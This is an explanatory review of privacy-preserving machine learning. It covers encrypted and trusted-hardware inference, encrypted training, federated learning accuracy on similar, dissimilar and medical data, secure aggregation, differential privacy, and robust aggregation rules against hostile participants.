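Their review also explains why it is hard to tell how much accuracy is lost for a given speedup. Better cryptography contributed to the gains in 49 of the 62 papers, but in all 49 something else also changed, such as the model, the hardware or how time was measured. Only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems was directly comparable, because one system was a deliberate reimplementation of the other. A developer who wants to know how protection affects accuracy should therefore run the same model on the same inputs with and without it.

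Most of these systems also assume the servers follow the rules and merely try to learn what they can. Das and colleagues counted 55 systems that make this assumption and only four that allow for a server that breaks the rules. Such a server could run a model that needs less computation than the agreed one, and the client might notice only that the answers had become worse.

### Running the original model in trusted hardware

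Trusted hardware keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area that the machine's operator can't read. Before sending anything, the client can ask the hardware for a signed statement of which software is running there. *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (2025) describes loading the model into protected memory and running it there in isolation. The model performs the same operations on the same numbers as it would without the protection, so its accuracy should not change.

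The slowdown is small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a 4–8% drop in throughput on Nvidia's H100, which shrank when more requests were processed together or inputs were longer. The study also ran Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters in the protected areas of Intel processors. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200, and notes that all data entering or leaving the protected area must be copied an extra time. Such fixed delays matter less with larger batches because each step takes longer. An extra 2 milliseconds adds 10% to a 20-millisecond step but only 1% to a 200-millisecond one.

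Poor configuration can add far more overhead than the protection itself. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports an overhead of 1–3% on Nvidia's B200 with suitable settings and 30–40% with the standard ones. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so the lower figure needs independent confirmation. Protection may also reduce the number of simultaneous requests a busy service can handle, as it did for the larger of two models in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

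Trusted hardware is the only one of the three methods that is fast enough today to be practical for ordinary conversation with a large language model. However, the client has to trust the chip maker and assume that the hardware has no flaws. The security of homomorphic encryption relies instead on a mathematical problem that researchers believe is hard.

### Training on encrypted data

Training is harder to encrypt than prediction. The service has to repeatedly run the network forwards, calculate gradients, update the weights and refresh the encrypted numbers. As the weights change, the internal values can move outside the range the polynomials were fitted for. The service also can't see whether training is going well, so a check such as early stopping would need the client to decrypt some results during training. *CryptoUNets* (2025) found only a handful of attempts to train neural networks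 on encrypted data.

Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a network on 4,800 encrypted MNIST images, passing through them ten times in about 49 minutes. The network was 90.35% accurate on test images, compared with 90.41% for an identical network trained without encryption. Using a graphics processor instead of an ordinary processor cut the time for 100 training updates from almost four hours to about five minutes.

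Encryption therefore lowered accuracy by 0.06 points, or six images in 10,000. But CryptoNets, which encrypted only the prediction step, had reached 99% on the same digits ten years earlier. Most of the nine-point difference must come from the small network, the short training and the use of only 4,800 of MNIST's 60,000 training images, since the unencrypted version scored about the same. Training on all 60,000 at the same speed would take about ten hours.

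## Does training without pooling the data lower accuracy?

Hospitals often can't send patient records to one another, and phone owners may not want a company to copy their messages. Federated learning lets them train a shared model anyway, because each participant trains on its own data and sends only changes to the model. How much accuracy this loses depends on the alternative. If the participants could pool their data, the shared model should be compared with one trained on the pool. Otherwise, it only needs to be more accurate than the models they could each train alone.

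McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the usual method, federated averaging (FedAvg). One round works as follows:

1. The server picks some participants at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each trains the model on its own data, often for several passes.
3. Each sends its new parameters back.
4. The server averages them, weighting each participant by its number of training examples.

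In symbols, w ← Σₖ (nₖ/n) · wₖ, where participant k has nₖ of the n examples and returns the parameters wₖ.

### How two participants can pull a model apart

Suppose a model predicts w · x, and two participants, A and B, have one record each. A's record has x = 1 and a correct output of 10, and B's has x = 2 and a correct output of 0. Their squared errors are (w − 10)² and 4w². Training on both records gives w = 2, with a total error of 80.

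Under FedAvg, A trains until w = 10 and B until w = 0, so the server's average is 5 and the total error is 125. Further rounds give the same average, because A returns to 10 and B to 0 each time. If each participant instead takes one small gradient step between averages, the model settles at 2, as with pooled data. With five steps of size 0.1 between averages, it settles at about 4.0. Averaging more often therefore reduces the error but requires more communication, which is usually the bottleneck when the participants are phones. If the same value of w were best for both participants, both would train towards it and averaging would not increase the error.

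### Similar and dissimilar data

When participants have similar data, federated training loses very little accuracy. McMahan and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images at random among 100 participants. Their federated method, FedAvg, reached 85% accuracy after 2,000 rounds, compared with 86% for ordinary training on the pooled images. In *FedPome*, which classifies pomegranate diseases from images split evenly among five participants, federated accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of pooled accuracy for all six networks. One of these networks scored 97.66% with pooled training but 94.53% when trained on only one participant's images.

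Dissimilar data can slow training, lower accuracy, or do both. When McMahan and colleagues gave most participants examples of only two of the ten handwritten digits, FedAvg took 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 20 for a random split. On harder tasks, dissimilar data also lowers accuracy. In *FedGPS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), FedAvg averaged 91.77% accuracy across five dissimilar splits of house-number photographs, about five points below pooled training.

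How much accuracy drops depends on how the participants' data differ. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) found the largest drops when participants had different classes, especially when each had only one. A participant that has only images of cats can lower its training loss by labelling every image a cat. Differences in the amount of data or the appearance of the inputs had little effect on FedAvg's accuracy. Even a moderate imbalance of classes can lower accuracy, though. On five small datasets in *Fed-IGTD* (2026), federated training lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 10.3 points.

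### Results from medical data

Haggenmüller, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning for Decentralized Artificial Intelligence in Melanoma Diagnostics*, trained models on 586 tissue slides from five German hospitals to tell melanomas from moles. They tested the models on 103 other slides from those hospitals and 336 from a sixth hospital.

Three studies from 2026 also include models trained by one participant alone:

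- Rubak, Haghighat and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular* *Canal*, divided 5,416 dental X-ray images among the eight dentists who had labelled them.
- Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the limits of localization*, predicted kidney injury after heart surgery with data from 23 US hospitals. They combined the predictions of separate hospital models instead of using FedAvg.
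- Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026), in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, used blood counts from 25 centres and a method that adapts the shared model to each centre.

The table gives each model's AUC, for which guessing scores 50%.

| Study | One participant alone | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haggenmüller and colleagues, same five hospitals | – | 85.8% | 90.2% |
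| Haggenmüller and colleagues, sixth hospital | – | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| Rubak and colleagues | 67.2% | 75.7% | 83.1% |
| Cao and colleagues | 77.0% | 82.6–84.1% | 85.6% |
| Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues | 84.5% | 87.2% | 87.2% |

Federated training beat training alone in all three studies that compared them. It recovered about half of the benefit of pooling for the dental images, 65% to 83% for the surgical patients, and all of it for the blood counts. The dental result may understate what FedAvg can do, because training lasted only five rounds.

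Small hospitals have the most to gain. In Cao and colleagues' study, five of the 23 hospitals had too few cases to train a model, and none of the 23 did best with its own model. About half of the total improvement came from combining just four hospitals.

The melanoma results are harder to interpret. The paper reports both differences as statistically significant, but the first test set had only 37 melanomas, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The AUC also doesn't measure performance at a single cutoff. At the cutoff the researchers used, the federated model detected 60% of the melanomas in the first test set, while the pooled model detected 84%. The federated model raised fewer false alarms, so a different cutoff might close much of this gap. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained hospital models gave a higher AUC than FedAvg on both test sets.

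Researchers can measure the accuracy lost by not pooling data only if they are able to pool it, so most such studies simulate a federation. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues cite a review in which about 5% of healthcare studies involved real deployment. *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* describes one such deployment, in which 71 institutions trained a model that outlined brain tumours about 25% better than the public model they started from. That figure does not compare the new model with one trained on pooled data.

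### Corrections for dissimilar data

One correction, FedProx, adds a penalty for moving the parameters far from the shared model during local training. In the two-participant example, a penalty of four times the squared distance makes the model settle at about 2.9 instead of 5. A stronger penalty would bring it closer to 2, but each round would change the model less.

SCAFFOLD instead corrects each local step by subtracting an estimate of the participant's own usual gradient and adding an estimate of the average gradient across all participants. At w = 2, A's gradient is −16 and B's is +16, so the average is zero. With exact estimates, both corrected gradients are zero and neither participant moves away from the pooled answer. In practice, the estimates come from earlier steps and can be out of date.

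These corrections don't reliably help in practice. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, FedProx scored 91.76%, almost the same as FedAvg, and SCAFFOLD scored 89.93%. The researchers were proposing a rival method, which may have biased their comparison, but *Federated Skewed Label Learning with Logits Fusion* (2023) also reports mixed results for FedProx on CIFAR-10. In the hardest of three settings, FedProx raised accuracy from 45.55% to 48.74%, a gain smaller than the variation between FedAvg runs. In the other two, it lowered accuracy by about three points.

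Another option is to adapt the model to each participant. FedPer shares most of the network but lets each participant keep its own final layers. A participant can also fine-tune the finished shared model on its own data. In *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), a study of recognising people's activities, the shared model was 81% accurate on everyone's data, 8 points below pooled training. Local fine-tuning improved its accuracy on each participant's own data. Adapting the model suits a phone with one owner, but a hospital whose future patients differ from its past ones may still need the shared model.

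### Adding updates without seeing them

Even if data stay on a phone, the model update it sends can reveal them. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple model based on word counts, whose gradient can show exactly which words a user typed.

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. In a common design, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed value, such as 100.

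| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True update | 5 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| Secret shared by A and B | +37 | −37 | | 0 |
| Secret shared by A and C | +61 | | −61 | 0 |
| Secret shared by B and C | | +24 | −24 | 0 |
| Number sent to the server | 3 | 95 | 17 | 15 |

The numbers participants send look random, but the secrets cancel in the total. FedAvg uses only that total, so hiding the individual updates changes the model only by rounding fractions to whole numbers. To weight the average, each participant multiplies its update by its number of examples before adding the secrets.

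The main drawback is the extra communication. If C loses its connection before sending anything, the server gets a total of 98 instead of 13, because C's secrets no longer cancel. Practical protocols therefore give the other participants backup information that lets them help the server remove the leftover secrets.

### Protecting everything from one person

Both the total and the finished model can still reveal something about a participant with unusual data. Differential privacy usually protects one record at a time, but one phone may hold thousands of records. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes how Google's phone keyboard instead protects all of a user's training examples together. The usual method is to clip each user's whole update to a maximum length and add noise to the total.

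The total amount of noise depends heavily on where it is added. If each of 10,000 devices adds enough noise to protect itself from the server, the total contains 100 times as much noise as if a trusted server had added that amount once. With secure aggregation, each device can add a hundredth as much noise, because the server sees only the total.

Google released a Spanish next-word model with a differential privacy guarantee in 2022. Its privacy budget (ε) was about 9.4 by a standard conversion, with δ at one in ten billion. By 2023, Google required differential privacy for all new Gboard language models trained without pooling the data, so it evidently considered the loss of accuracy acceptable for suggesting words.

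Hiding each user's contribution is easy for a keyboard with a huge number of users. Smaller datasets need more noise, so protecting each of the 100 participants in the CIFAR-10 experiment would take about 500 times as much noise as protecting each of the 50,000 images. Even protecting single images at a privacy budget of 1 lowered one network's accuracy by 32 points. A federation of 25 hospitals could not realistically hide a whole hospital's contribution, but each hospital could use differentially private training to protect individual patients.

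### Rules that tolerate hostile participants

A poisoner of pooled data can only alter examples, but a hostile participant can send any update it likes. Suppose four honest participants propose changes of 1, 2, 2 and 3 to a parameter, and a fifth sends 100. The average is 21.6. Three common rules limit the damage:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately, here 2. Hostile participants must be a minority.
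- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest few values of each parameter and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end gives 2.33. It must drop at least as many values at each end as there are hostile participants.
- Krum keeps one participant's entire update. If it expects f hostile participants among n, it adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. With f = 1, the totals are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 19,013, so it picks an update of 2.

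Krum's guarantee usually requires n ≥ 2f + 3. With four participants and f = 1, a server can still run Krum, but the guarantee doesn't apply. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) distinguishes the condition for running Krum from the condition for its guarantee. It also notes that, with four participants, the median is identical to a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end.

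The limits apply to each round, as *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out. When the server picks 10 participants at random, Krum can tolerate up to three hostile ones. If 20 of the 100 participants are hostile, about one round in nine will include more than three.

### The accuracy lost by rejecting honest updates

These rules rely on honest updates being similar. If the fifth participant in the example is a hospital that treats a rare disease, its update of 100 may be honest, but all three rules would still give it little or no weight.

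*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) measured this loss of accuracy on handwritten digits. The tests without attackers used data in which some digits were much rarer than others. The paper also tested an attack in which 5 of 25 participants copied an honest participant's update, which gave that participant's data too much influence.

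| Rule | Similar data, no attack | Dissimilar data, no attack | Dissimilar data, copying attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% | 37.33% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% | 64.27% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% | 91.53% |

When the data were dissimilar and nobody was attacking, the median lowered accuracy by 18 points because the model learned mainly the common digits. The trimmed mean wasn't in this comparison, but it also discards unusual values. The plain average did best under the copying attack, though a single extreme update could ruin it.

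Centred clipping keeps every update but limits how far each can move the result from a starting guess. It lost almost no accuracy here. Karimireddy and colleagues also propose bucketing, in which the server averages random groups of updates before applying a rule such as Krum. The group averages resemble one another more than the individual updates do, so the rule is less likely to reject honest updates. But one hostile update can corrupt its group's average, so groups of two can double the share of hostile inputs to the rule.

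### Screening updates that nobody can see

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. If B had submitted 80 instead of 8 in the earlier example, it would have sent 67 instead of 95. Both numbers look random, and the server could compute only the total, 87.

A server could apply secure aggregation within small groups and compare the group totals. *DSFL* (2025) proposes a group-based design with two servers. Larger groups hide each member better but make hostile updates harder to screen out. With 10 hostile participants among 100, about 58% of random groups of five contain none of them, compared with 33% of groups of ten. A median over the groups of ten would therefore usually fail.

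Participants could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an update meets a rule, such as a maximum length, without revealing the update. ByzSFL, a 2025 proposal, combines such proofs with robust aggregation. A length limit would stop an update of 100 but not the copying attack, whose updates are as short as honest participants' updates.

*PRoVeFL* (2026) runs the screening rules on encrypted updates. Without an attack, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached about 90% accuracy under each of three rules, including Krum and the trimmed mean, whether or not the updates were encrypted. Accuracy fell only slightly when 40% of participants were hostile. Encryption adds computing time, and it would not stop Krum from rejecting an honest hospital's unusual update.
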